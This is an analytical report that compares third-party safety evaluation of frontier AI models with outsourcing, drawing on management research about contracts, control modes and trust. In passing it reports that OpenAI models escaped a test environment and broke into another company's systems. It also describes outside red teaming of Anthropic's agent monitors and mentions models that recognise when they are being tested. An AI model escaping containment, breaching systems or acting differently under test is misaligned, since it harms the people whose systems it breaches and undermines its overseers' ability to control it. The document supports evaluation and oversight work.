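# Third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI models seen as outsourcing: control, access and independence

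## Third-party evaluation and the comparison with outsourcing

In third-party evaluation of frontier AI, an organisation other than the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or examines how the developer keeps the model safe. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at a year behind the state of the art. The companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of their safety testing themselves, but have let outsiders do some of it since at least 2023. Third-party evaluation became a political issue as well as a technical one in 2026, after OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

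### What a safety evaluation involves

An ordinary benchmark measures how good a model is at something. A safety evaluation starts from a way the model could lead to harm, such as coaching an amateur through making a pathogen, and is designed to produce evidence on whether the model can do that, whether it tends to, and whether the safeguards would stop it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four methods that this government team uses. The cheapest is a large set of questions, with a second language model marking the answers against a rubric from human experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a long task, often to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, human specialists try to get the model to help with a crime or to break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare people using the model with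 people using only existing tools, such as internet search, on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The institute plans to start with the cheaper methods and move on to the more expensive ones. Automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something worrying, staff test the model by hand for a week or two. Full red teaming takes several weeks.

None of this certifies a model as safe. The institute thinks the science is too young for that, and a test that finds nothing dangerous may have been too short or too clumsy. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst the system can do. So someone who sees only a clean result cannot tell whether the evaluation was careful.

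Some outside work involves no testing. Redwood Research's Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, separates generating facts from analysing evidence. Measuring whether a model can hack a server generates a fact. Analysing evidence includes judging whether the evidence supports a developer's own risk report, as the non-profit METR did with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. People call both kinds of work evaluation, but the skills differ, and Buck doubts that the same organisation should do both.

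### Why developers bring in outsiders

The developers' own account comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body whose members build frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons:

- Confirmation: an outsider checks the developer's tests, by re-running them or by reviewing whether they measure what they should and whether the conclusions follow.
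- Robustness: an outsider applies methods of its own choosing to the same model, in case the developer's methods missed something.
- Supplementation: the developer needs specialist knowledge it lacks, or more people during a busy period of testing.

Writers outside the industry put more weight on developers' motives. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, recall that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. They expect AI developers to face similar incentives, including an incentive not to look too hard for such evidence. Brundage and colleagues add that internal safety teams face pressure to sign off in time for a launch. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), governments, regulators and customers may also trust a developer more if evaluators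 can work more independently and in more depth.

Outsiders have found problems that insiders missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One person can test only a small part of a large company's safeguards in three weeks, which if anything makes the result more worrying.

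### Who the outsiders are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is probably the best known of the non-profits. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, and then seems to have gone without special access for a while, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the early tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the results to affect a release. Transluce and Redwood Research are also non-profits, and Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, in the same group.

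Some evaluators are commercial firms. The security company Irregular tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic joined with the consultancy Accenture in autumn 2026 to set up a full-service evaluation practice.

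Governments have their own testers. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have each tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Government testers can draw on national-security expertise that private evaluators mostly lack.

Some evaluators take money from the developers they test, while others, including METR, say they do not. Several have begun to work as embedded evaluators, inside a developer's systems and sometimes its offices. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised.

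### How much of the testing they do

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's behaviour, the risks the developer considered and the tests it relied on. Brundage and colleagues liken system cards to financial statements, which a company prepares but somebody independent still has to check.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to whoever carried it out. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves (about 353), and others ran only about 166. The same outside evaluators recurred across developers.

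The split is only a rough guide, because the count gives a quick question set the same weight as weeks of red teaming. It also depends on what developers disclose. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, and other cards leave out most details of method. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* observes that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it is blurred. If an outsider writes the questions and the developer's staff run them, it is not obvious who did the evaluation. Still, there would have to be a lot of undisclosed outside work to change the basic finding that developers mostly test their own models.

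*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined how 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources covered harms such as bias, loss of privacy and environmental damage, and found the developers' reporting sparse and often superficial. But much third-party research on these harms needs no help from the developer. When an academic tests a public model on her own initiative, the developer has not handed her any work. The comparison with outsourcing applies only where a developer commissions or invites an evaluation.

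### The comparison

Outsourcing means having an outside supplier do work that the client could do, or used to do, itself. When a third-party evaluation fits this definition, the developer is the client, the evaluator is the contractor, and the evaluation is the outsourced work. A client that outsources work loses some of its power to direct and monitor it, and management researchers have long studied this loss and how clients respond.

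Supplementation fits this description well. A developer short of virologists hires some from outside, much as it might hire outside lawyers. The other two functions fit less well. A developer cannot independently confirm its own results, because however often it repeats its tests, others still have only its word for the outcome.

A company that outsources its office cleaning can see whether the floors are clean and change cleaners if they are not. In safety evaluation, a developer may be unhappy with its evaluator because the evaluator did the job well, and the people with the most at stake in a truthful answer are not parties to the contract. Anderljung and colleagues name users, civil society and policymakers; Brundage and colleagues add investors and insurers. These people rarely see the test, and they usually cannot see the contract either, since developers and evaluators tend to negotiate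 confidential terms case by case.

No author seems to have explicitly compared third-party evaluation with outsourcing. Writers on AI evaluation usually compare it with financial auditing, and their standard warning is the energy company Enron and its compliant auditor. Anderljung and colleagues come closest to the outsourcing comparison. Crediting earlier work by Raji and others, they argue that a developer must give up some control over four decisions: who the evaluators are and how they are paid, what they examine and by what methods, what access they get, and what happens to the results. A client in an ordinary outsourcing contract would expect a large say in all four. The comparison therefore draws on two literatures, one on managing contractors and one on scrutinising AI developers, and has to be supported with evidence collected for other purposes.

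The outsourcing literature normally treats a client's loss of control as a drawback, to be kept as low as the work allows, whereas Anderljung and colleagues consider some loss of control necessary for an evaluation to be worth anything. Kalkar and colleagues, writing in November 2026, think developers have given up little control so far. By their account, frontier companies still largely decide what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public sees.

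An organisation can hand over the work of an evaluation while keeping the decisions. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call this difference a "control gap" in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. Their main example is a 2025 joint exercise between government institutes. Researchers from Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and are listed as co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that the Kenyan team ran a model. Kenya's partners were other governments, but the same division could arise between a developer and its evaluator. Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and findings, and report them, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing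 power and access. Under their definition, the evaluators must also be able to repeat the tests and continue evaluating over time.

### Two processes, and two kinds of control

Third-party evaluation involves two processes run by different organizations. The developer hands over the evaluation itself, which consists of choosing tests, running them and deciding what the results mean. It still trains its models, uses them internally and releases them. The evaluator examines this second process and may object to it, but does not run it. In the March 2026 exercise, METR carried out the attacks while Anthropic went on operating the monitors. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in, although they could not query the model involved. OpenAI stayed in charge of its models and infrastructure.

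Unless control over the evaluation is distinguished from control over the release, a concession on one can be mistaken for a concession on the other. A developer that let an evaluator design every test and then ignored the findings would have given up much of its control over the evaluation but none over the release. The distinction was easier to see when outsiders mostly tested the finished model shortly before launch, which was the usual practice until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Evaluators now also examine a developer's monitoring and internal procedures, and in confirmation work the developer outsources an evaluation of its own evaluations.

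The phrase "loss of control" has two meanings here. In AI safety it means that people can no longer direct or correct an AI system. Brundage and colleagues distinguish a passive form, in which humans cannot monitor or correct the system, from an active one, in which the system resists them. Cotra (2026) uses the phrase in this sense in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent. In research on outsourcing, the phrase means that a client has less power to direct and observe a contractor's work. The two meanings are unrelated, but both apply when a developer asks outsiders to test whether its model could escape human control, because the developer also accepts that it will not fully control the test. From here on, "loss of control" has the outsourcing meaning.

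The comparison with outsourcing raises two questions. The first is how much control over an evaluation a developer gives up when it brings in outsiders. The second is whether the ways clients have found to make up for that loss of control still work when the contractor must be free to report unfavorable findings about the client.

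## How clients control work done by contractors

A manager can walk over and see how an employee's work is going. This is harder with a contractor, but the difficulty does not always matter.

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, describes a parts distributor whose purchasing department of 22 employees bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped the items had about 1,400 employees, including about 150 managers. Foremen there watched the workers, asked why they did a job a certain way, moved them to other tasks and checked each person's output at the end of the day. The purchasing officers did none of this and instead asked three or four manufacturers for a price, considered what they knew about each one's reliability, and placed an order.

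So buying from outside can take very little supervision if the buyer can judge the quality of what it receives. Quality is easy to check in a standard machine part, but not in much of what companies now outsource.

### What a client gives up

The foremen could give orders because the workers were employees. In exchange for pay, an employee lets a superior decide, within limits, what the job is as it goes along. Ouchi points out that an organisation can therefore write a fairly small set of rules for 90% of what happens (an illustrative figure) and leave the other 10% to whoever is in charge. A contractor has agreed only to what is in the contract, so a client that wants something else has to ask, and probably pay extra.

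The client also stops seeing the work every day. The contractor's staff answer to their own managers, often in another building or country, and the client mostly sees reports and finished products. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, explains that only the contractor then knows how hard it worked, so a client that pays for effort may not get it.

A client that outsources work can also gradually lose the skill to judge it. When the computer services company EDS took over Blue Cross's data processing in 1963, it also took over responsibility for the insurer's computer staff. A deal like that may leave the client with few people who can tell good work from bad. Large outsourcing contracts often run for five to ten years, so the client may not notice the loss until it wants to change contractor. *Information Systems Outsourcing* (Hirschheim, Heinzl and Dibbern, 2014) repeats the usual advice to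 keep enough expertise in-house to avoid total dependence. AI developers are better placed to do this than most clients because they still run most of their own evaluations.

Clients are often disappointed with outsourcing. Barthélemy (2003), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Outsourcing*, surveyed nearly a hundred outsourcing efforts in Europe and the United States and traced most of the failures to seven mistakes, including writing a poor contract and losing control over the outsourced activity. HR Reporter's *Terminating a contract for cause is a last-resort move that rarely happens* cites a Canadian research centre that found similar causes, including vague definitions of the service and weak management on either side. In one survey cited in the article, three-quarters of American managers said outsourcing had fallen short of their expectations. In another, which covered 650 organisations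 in 32 countries, nearly 40% said that up to half of their contracts had failed to bring the expected benefits, yet 89% of clients planned to keep outsourcing at least as much as before.

These figures compare results with what managers had hoped for, so they do not show whether the clients would have done better by keeping the work in-house. The 89% suggests that many thought they would not have.

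A client that cannot give a contractor orders can, in principle, still threaten to end the contract. But nobody the Canadian centre interviewed, on either side, had seen a contract end early strictly because of poor performance. The threat may have some effect even if nobody carries it out, but it is less suited to dealing with small mistakes than supervision by a foreman, who can correct them the same afternoon.

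### Checking results, watching methods, or trusting people

Ouchi observes that people who work together share only some of their objectives. Controlling their work requires measuring their actions or the results, the only two things that can be measured.

Under outcome control, the client specifies the result it wants and rewards or penalises the contractor accordingly. This works only if somebody can measure the result reasonably precisely and soon enough to act on it. Under behaviour control, the client specifies the methods and checks that the contractor follows them. The client must therefore know which methods lead to a good result and be able to see whether the contractor is using them.

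Ouchi illustrates the possible combinations with four workplaces:

- In a tin-can factory, managers understand the process so well that they can watch the machines and know good cans are coming out without looking at the cans. Behaviour control is enough.
- In a fashion boutique, nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but the sales figures and the markdowns on leftover stock show which buyers are good at it. The owner uses outcome control.
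- In the Apollo moon programme, engineers could specify every step, and everyone would know whether the capsule came back. Either form of control was possible. Because a single failure would have been so costly, it made sense to have hundreds of controllers monitoring the steps.
- In a company's research laboratory, nobody can write rules that lead to a discovery, and it may take fifty years for people to appreciate one. Neither form of control works.

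The laboratory has to rely on what Ouchi calls clan control. It hires people whose long training has taught them what good work is, and uses seminars, professional societies and publication to maintain those standards. Kirsch (1997), in *Portfolios of Control Modes and IS Project Management*, counts self-control as a fourth mode, in which people direct and check their own work. Kirsch classes outcome and behaviour control as formal, and clan and self-control as informal.

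Informal control demands a lot of the people involved. Eisenhardt explains that an organisation can tolerate people with different goals if it measures their performance precisely, or imprecise measurement if their goals are similar, but it cannot easily do without both. Shared values also take time to develop. Ouchi thinks that a clan copes badly with high turnover and people from varied backgrounds, and is therefore almost unworkable as the main form of control in a modern organisation. Clan control is presumably even harder to achieve with a contractor that has its own owners and culture.

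Eisenhardt adds two points from agency theory, the branch of economics that deals with delegated work. First, a client that cannot see what the contractor is doing can make behaviour control possible by paying for progress reports, audits or an extra layer of managers. Second, paying by results moves risk onto the contractor. Results depend partly on luck, so a contractor may do good work and still miss the target, and it will want extra pay for taking that risk. The client therefore has to compare the cost of observing the work with the cost of measuring the results plus this extra pay.

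To test these ideas, Eisenhardt surveyed the 95 specialty shops in a shopping centre near San Francisco and got usable answers from 54. A fixed salary or hourly wage counted as behaviour control and commission as outcome control. The main factor was how far a manager could reduce the selling job to a routine. Shops tended to pay a salary where staff only worked the till and commission where staff spent a long time advising each customer. This factor and three others (how closely managers could supervise staff, how costly a commission scheme was to run, and how risky the trade was) correctly classified 45 of the 54 shops, or 83%. Guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 61%.

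This evidence supports the theory fairly well as a description of what employers choose. It does not show that their choices were good, and it concerns shop assistants, who are employees, not contractors.

### Where four outsourced jobs fit

Ouchi's two conditions make a two-by-two table. They suggest where to place payroll, software development, a penetration test and a dangerous-capability evaluation, none of which appear in his original.

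| | The client knows which methods work and can observe them | The client does not know which methods work, or cannot observe them |
|---|---|---|
| **The client can measure the result** | Outcome or behaviour control (Apollo programme; payroll) | Outcome control (fashion boutique; software development) |
| **The client cannot measure the result** | Behaviour control (tin-can factory; penetration test) | Clan control or self-control (research laboratory; dangerous-capability evaluation) |

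Outsourced payroll is easy to control because the steps are familiar and a mistake soon puts the wrong amount in someone's bank account. The client can audit the procedure or check the payslips, whichever is cheaper.

A client that contracts out software can run the finished program and check whether it meets the requirements, but it cannot write down the steps that lead a programmer to a good design. This is a simplification, because some faults appear only years later, and a client with good programmers of its own can learn a lot by reading the code.

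In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack its computer systems and report the weaknesses. The company can confirm any weakness they report, but if they report none, it cannot tell whether the systems are secure or the testers made too little effort. But penetration testing has established routines, so the company can specify which systems to attack, for how many days and with which techniques, and can ask for a log of everything the testers tried. These requirements guarantee only a minimum of effort, since they cannot specify the improvisation that the best testers do.

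A dangerous-capability evaluation has the same problem with clean results, and evaluators, unlike penetration testers, have few established routines to follow. The developer may be able to watch closely, for instance by logging every prompt if the evaluator uses the model through the developer's systems. This monitoring helps only if someone there knows which prompts a good evaluator would have tried.

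Some parts of an evaluation are easier to control. A fixed set of questions with a marking scheme is routine, so the developer can check each step and rerun the test. Expert red teaming is harder to control because it is much closer to laboratory research. If the field settles on standard methods, more of the work will become like penetration testing, and developers will be able to control it by specifying procedures.

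Until then, under the theory, developers would rely on clan control or self-control for the most difficult evaluations. Clan control depends on both sides having the same goals, but a developer and an evaluator who both want to prevent a catastrophe may still disagree about whether to launch a model on a particular date.

### Why contracts leave gaps

One company formally controls another's work mostly through a contract, and contracts are expensive to write and enforce. Economists call these expenses transaction costs, which include everything a deal costs apart from the price of the work. Some arise before signing, when the parties try to foresee problems and negotiate who will deal with them. Others arise afterwards, when the client checks the work and the parties argue about things they did not foresee. *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs*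 (Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Finkelstein, 2016) treats the design of a software contract as a trade-off between the costs before signing and those after. A short contract is cheap to agree on but may lead to expensive arguments later.

Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, argues that transaction costs arise when the parties want different things and it is hard to tell how well somebody has performed. If the parties want different things but performance is easy to judge, an ordinary market works well. The distributor's suppliers wanted high prices and its purchasing officers wanted low ones, but both could see whether a part met the description.

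A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every situation that could arise. Lawyers can get reasonably close to this for payroll, but not for uncertain work, because there are too many situations to cover. If a job has ten stages, each stage can turn out in three ways, and the right next step depends on everything that has happened so far, the whole job can go in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. Even that figure holds only if the parties can list the three possibilities in advance. In research, and in much safety testing, the most valuable results are the ones nobody thought to list. For example, an evaluator who notices on the third day that the model seems to recognise when it is being tested will need to change the plan in ways the contract could not have specified.

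The contract is therefore incomplete, and someone has to decide what to do about situations it doesn't cover. Within a company the boss decides, but two separate companies have to bargain, and by then the contractor knows more about the job than the client does and would be expensive to replace. The payment terms determine who pays for unexpected costs. If the contract covers time and expenses, the client pays and may struggle to tell whether the extra work was necessary. If the contractor has agreed to a fixed price and detailed targets, it bears the extra costs and has a reason to do no more than the contract requires.

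The parties may also read the same document differently because they know different things. Nuwangi, Sedera and Srivastava (2013), in *Information Systems Development Outsourcing*, interviewed 20 people and examined eight projects at a company that built stock-market software and had another company test it. They warn that sticking rigidly to a vague requirements document can make a project fail. This is probably the closest work in these studies to an AI evaluation, because the contractor's job was to find faults in the client's product. But the software company wanted to hear about the faults, and the testers had no duty to tell anyone else.

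### Which controls clients choose

Clients usually add or change controls as a project goes on. Choudhury and Sabherwal (2003), in *Portfolios of Control in Outsourced Software Development Projects*, followed the controls in five outsourced projects from start to finish. Outcome controls dominated, especially at the beginning. This fits software development's place in the table, since a client can set requirements and deadlines without knowing how to write the program. Clients often added behaviour controls later, along with measures to help the contractor control itself. Clan control appeared in only two of the five projects, where client and contractor shared goals and interacted often enough to develop shared values.

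The clients generally began with simple controls and added many more after the work started to go wrong. Five cases are too few to show how common this is, but it is what one would expect when contracts are incomplete, because clients discover the gaps through the problems they cause.

Rustagi, King and Kirsch (2008), in *Predictors of Formal Control Usage in IT Outsourcing Partnerships*, studied what makes a client use more or less formal control. They defined the amount of control as the variety of formal mechanisms a client uses and how much it uses them. They used data from 138 matched client-contractor pairs in eight large, long-running outsourcing arrangements.

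Clients used less formal control when they had technical knowledge, knew how to manage contractor relationships, or trusted the contractor highly. They used more when the task was uncertain. How close the work was to the client's core business made no detectable difference.

The result on uncertainty fits poorly with the two-by-two table. Clients used more formal control when tasks were uncertain, although the table implies that formal control should work badly when nobody can specify a task well. They may have been paying for information they would otherwise lack, as Eisenhardt suggests, or they may have asked for reports and milestones because they were nervous. The study measured how much control clients used but not how well it worked, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

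The study also cannot show that trust leads to lighter control, because interfering less may itself improve a client's relationship with its contractor. Its 138 pairs come from eight arrangements, so they are not independent cases. If the pattern did carry over to AI evaluation, a developer with little expertise of its own and little trust in outside evaluators would impose the most rules on them, and would do so in the most uncertain kinds of testing, where rules help least.

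### Whether the controls work

*The Role of Organizational Controls and Boundary Spanning in Software Development Outsourcing* points out that researchers have paid more attention to which controls clients choose than to the effects of those controls. The studies that do examine effects offer limited support for formal control.

Tiwana and Keil (2009), in *Control in Internal and Outsourced Software Projects*, compared 57 outsourced projects with 79 internal ones, each in a different organisation. Managers tried harder to control the outsourced projects, but more control was associated with better performance only in the internal ones. To explain this, Tiwana and Keil distinguish attempting control, for example by demanding weekly reports, from achieving it. Fear of being cheated leads a client to attempt control. To achieve it, the client needs information about the work and a working relationship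 with the people doing it, and it is likely to have less of both when the work is outsourced.

It may also matter what the client tries to control. The largest of these studies covers 390 outsourcing contracts between one big technology contractor and 194 clients in the United States and Canada, from 2007 to 2009. Langer, Mani and Srikanth (2014), in *Client Satisfaction Versus Profitability*, compared three kinds of formal control:

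- Output controls are targets for results. The researchers counted the service levels and performance objectives in each contract.
- Activity controls concern how the contractor works. The researchers recorded whether it used a set of efficiency practices known as lean methods, and how well it handled matters such as data security, compliance and reporting, on an eight-point scale.
- Capability controls concern the resources the contractor uses. The researchers counted its service centres in rich countries and in emerging markets.

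An outside research firm interviewed the clients, usually for more than an hour, and asked them to rate their satisfaction on eleven questions. The contractor itself rated each contract's financial health.

Activity controls had the best results. Clients were more satisfied when the contractor used lean methods and when it scored well on security, compliance and reporting. Contracts with high scores in those areas were also in better financial shape. Capability controls had mixed results, with clients more satisfied with centres in rich countries and less satisfied with centres in emerging markets. Contracts with more output targets did worse financially. Langer and colleagues also report that clients were less satisfied when there were more targets, but in their main regressions that link is too weak to distinguish from chance. They suggest that strategic work changes too much for the parties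 to set its results in advance.

The findings on output and capability controls changed between versions of the study. *Client Satisfaction versus Profitability* (Langer, Mani and Srikanth, 2013), the conference version, reports broadly the same results as the 2014 chapter. But in the final analysis, which covered 390 contracts, Langer and Mani (2018) found instead that capability controls were positive for both satisfaction and profit, and that output controls affected the two differently (*Impact of Formal Controls on Client Satisfaction and Profitability*). Only the benefit of activity controls appears in all three versions.

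The eight-point scale measured how well the contractor's controls were working rather than how many the client had imposed, so the finding may partly reflect that clients like well-run contractors. Langer and colleagues expected activity controls to please clients partly because frequent reporting makes clients more aware of the contractor's effort, which could raise satisfaction without improving the work.

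Client satisfaction is the wrong measure of a safety evaluator's work, because a developer may be most satisfied with the evaluator that finds the fewest problems. It is a reasonable measure when the client is the one who has to live with the result.

Almost all of this research is about information technology, and most of it consists of surveys and small sets of cases. None of the studies randomly assigned forms of control to contracts, so a project's difficulty may have led to heavy control rather than resulted from it. Little of the research covers the contractor's side. *IT Outsourcing Success* notes that few studies of ongoing outsourcing relationships have been published, and that most of them take the customer's point of view.

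*Intra- and inter-organizational controls in outsourcing* (Joy, 2021) is a field study with 58 participants at a large Indian technology contractor. Teams there answered both to the client's managers, who had their own requirements, and to the contractor's managers, who wanted profitable projects and a good reputation and tracked how long each employee spent on each task. When these demands conflicted or accumulated, the teams modified the controls in practice. Joy thinks this may partly explain the gap between the control clients attempt and the control they achieve. Evaluators' staff could easily end up in the same position, subject to both the developer's rules and their own organisation's standards.

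## Working with little control: retained expertise, trust and relationship management

Adding controls to outsourced work often fails to improve it, so a client may be tempted to try minimal control instead. The client then specifies and supervises as little as it can, and relies on its relationship with the contractor and on the contractor's competence.

Working with little control is easy when anyone can recognise a bad result, as with machine parts. It is harder with a service whose requirements keep changing, but some clients manage it. Lin and Vaia (2015), in *The Concept of Governance in IT Outsourcing*, reviewed 34 articles from leading information-systems journals. They quote 1995 research by Clark, Zmud and McCray, in which the happiest clients had only a few tightly defined contract terms and handled most other matters through joint agreements on broader objectives.

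Those clients still had contracts and objectives, and perhaps they could keep the terms few because the work was already going well. But the finding fits with Rustagi, King and Kirsch's finding that knowledgeable and trusting clients use less formal control. Minimal control seems to suit clients who could supervise the work if they had to, whereas a client that supervises little because nobody on its staff understands the work any more can only hope that it goes well.

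### What the client has to keep

Feeny and Willcocks asked which skills a company must keep in-house even if it outsources most of its computing. In *Core IS Capabilities for Exploiting Information Technology* (1998), they drew on interviews at 61 organisations about the role of the chief information officer, and on separate research into outsourcing. They arrived at nine capabilities. Five concern the company's own use of technology: leadership, seeing what technology could do for the business, getting technical and business staff to talk to each other, planning the overall design of the systems, and fixing urgent technical problems. The other four concern contractors:

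- Informed buying means knowing the market, deciding what to outsource and to whom, and leading the negotiations.
- Contract facilitation gives everyone who uses the service a single person to go to when something goes wrong.
- Contract monitoring holds the contractor to the contract and compares its work with what others in the market offer.
- Vendor development looks for ways in which the contractor could do more than the contract requires, to the benefit of both sides.

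The roles of facilitator and monitor are hard for one person to combine, because a facilitator wants to solve the immediate problem quickly, while a monitor worries that the quick solution will set a bad precedent.

Companies that outsourced in a hurry underestimated how much monitoring they would need. A defence industry manager told the researchers that one business unit had sixteen people working on contracts, six of them only on monitoring. Feeny and Willcocks found that even monitoring needs people with long technical experience. Someone without it can check whether reports arrive on time but not whether they make sense.

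A good relationship can also disappear when people change jobs. The contract manager at a large American bank complained that its contractor, though penalized only once in more than two years, did nothing beyond what the contract required. The contractor's management had changed, and the new managers followed the contract instead of the understandings the two sides had reached at the start.

Feeny and Willcocks advise companies to plan for all this before they sign, because changing contractors later is expensive. One company put more than fifty person-years into negotiating a ten-year contract worth about $700 million. The new chief executive of an energy utility considered technology essential to his plans, but discovered that his predecessor had outsourced the whole computing department. He had to hire someone to rebuild part of it.

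Gelderman, Khieroe and colleagues (2019), in *IT outsourcing*, seem to contradict some of this. They surveyed 137 managers of outsourced projects, reached through the Dutch branch of a large technology firm. Projects went better where the client was good at managing suppliers. The client's own skill in managing IT had no statistically significant effect, and Gelderman and colleagues conclude that clients may not need much of it. But their estimate for IT skill was slightly larger than the one for supplier management (0.19 against 0.17 on a standardised scale), though much less precise. So the survey supports the advice to keep people who can manage contractors, but doesn't show whether those people also need to understand the technology.

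### Can a good relationship replace a contract?

Relational governance is the trust, informal understandings and information-sharing habits through which two companies run a deal from day to day. Lin and Vaia include in it the "psychological contract", meaning what people on each side believe they owe each other. They review research by Kim, Shin and Lee (2013) in which the formal contract affected the outcome only through whether the client felt the contractor had broken these unwritten obligations.

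Many researchers used to see contracts and relationships as substitutes. On this view, a client that insists on a long contract shows it expects the contractor to cheat, and a contractor that feels distrusted will do only what the contract requires.

Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, tested the opposite idea by surveying senior corporate managers about how their companies bought information services. More customised contracts tended to come with more relational governance, and the combination was associated with better performance of the arrangement.

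Zenger explains the result in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. The contract leaves the client with less to take on trust, which makes it easier to trust the contractor with the rest. Managers often say they never look at the contract, but Zenger thinks they are talking about established relationships, and that the contract may have been vital at the beginning. A contract also makes a relationship easier to leave, and therefore less risky to start.

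A single survey cannot show whether contracts created the trust or whether managers worked harder on both in the deals they cared about. In the conclusion quoted in CIOindex's *Are Contracts a Substitute for Supplier Relationship Management?*, Poppo and Zenger ask for research that follows relationships over time and measures contract clauses more precisely.

Later research mostly finds that contractual and relational governance both help, but is divided on whether each makes the other more useful. *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) combined 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations. It found that more contractual governance went with more trust and stronger shared norms, and that all three together improved performance and reduced cheating. But *Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process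 Outsourcing* (Rai, Keil and colleagues, 2012) found in 335 outsourcing ventures that relational factors mattered more to client satisfaction than contractual ones, and that the two worked as substitutes.

These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because "substitute" has a narrow meaning in such research. Suppose that satisfaction depends on the contract (C) and the relationship (R) like this:

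satisfaction = a + bC + cR + dCR

A good contract and a good relationship are complements if each adds more when the other is present, and substitutes if each adds less. For example, a client might score 4 with neither, 6 with only a good contract, 7 with only a good relationship and 8 with both. The contract adds two points without a good relationship and only one with it, so the two are substitutes, but the client still does best with both. The finding by Rai and colleagues is therefore a reason to spend less time on the contract when trust is high, but not to do without one.

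Whether contracts and relationships support or replace each other may also change over time. Huber, Fischer and colleagues (2013), in *A Process Model of Complementarity and Substitution of Contractual and Relational Governance*, identified four ways in which they come to do one or the other.

Reviews of the field have moved in the same direction. Lacity, Khan and Willcocks (2009), in *A review of the IT outsourcing literature*, covered 191 articles and found relationship management to be a perennial theme. Lin and Vaia report that this review linked success to strong contractual and relational governance, including clear contracts, open communication and high trust. Lin and Vaia think contracts work well when the business is fairly steady but need more flexible arrangements around them when it is not. Lacity, Khan and Yan (2016), in *Review of the Empirical Business Services Sourcing Literature*,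 describe a more nuanced interaction between the two kinds of governance than earlier reviews had. They count 741 findings on IT outsourcing and 615 on business process outsourcing in those earlier reviews.

The most worrying findings for AI evaluation are that relational governance was less strongly associated with good performance when performance was hard to measure, and that its benefits declined when the parties relied on repeated partnerships (Poppo, Zhou and Zenger, 2008). Dangerous-capability evaluation is hard to measure, and the same few evaluators keep working with the same few developers. Trust is therefore likely to be least effective as a safeguard in the kind of work where formal control is also weakest.

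### What carries over to evaluation

Most practices that make up for light supervision are useful even if the parties don't trust each other. They prevent misunderstandings and wasted time, which is important when an evaluator has only three weeks to test a model.

The simplest measure is a named liaison, the developer's equivalent of a contract facilitator, who has to find the right engineer the same day when the evaluator's account stops working or the model starts returning errors. The Frontier Model Forum recommends clear communication channels and well-defined scopes of work for outside experts who supplement a developer's team. It would be sensible to give the liaison no part in deciding whether the evaluator's conclusions are acceptable, because helping with access shouldn't bring influence over the findings. Feeny and Willcocks give much the same reason for separating facilitation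 from monitoring.

The developer and evaluator also need scoping talks to agree on what the evaluation will test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) distinguishes three claims that an evaluation might support: that a model can do something, that its safeguards withstand some kind of attack, or that one model does better than another. Each needs a different "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after a mistake. To compare models fairly, an evaluator keeps the harness and budget fixed or uses a standard set of harnesses. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, the evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and a realistic budget, because a model that fails with a basic standard harness might succeed with a better one.

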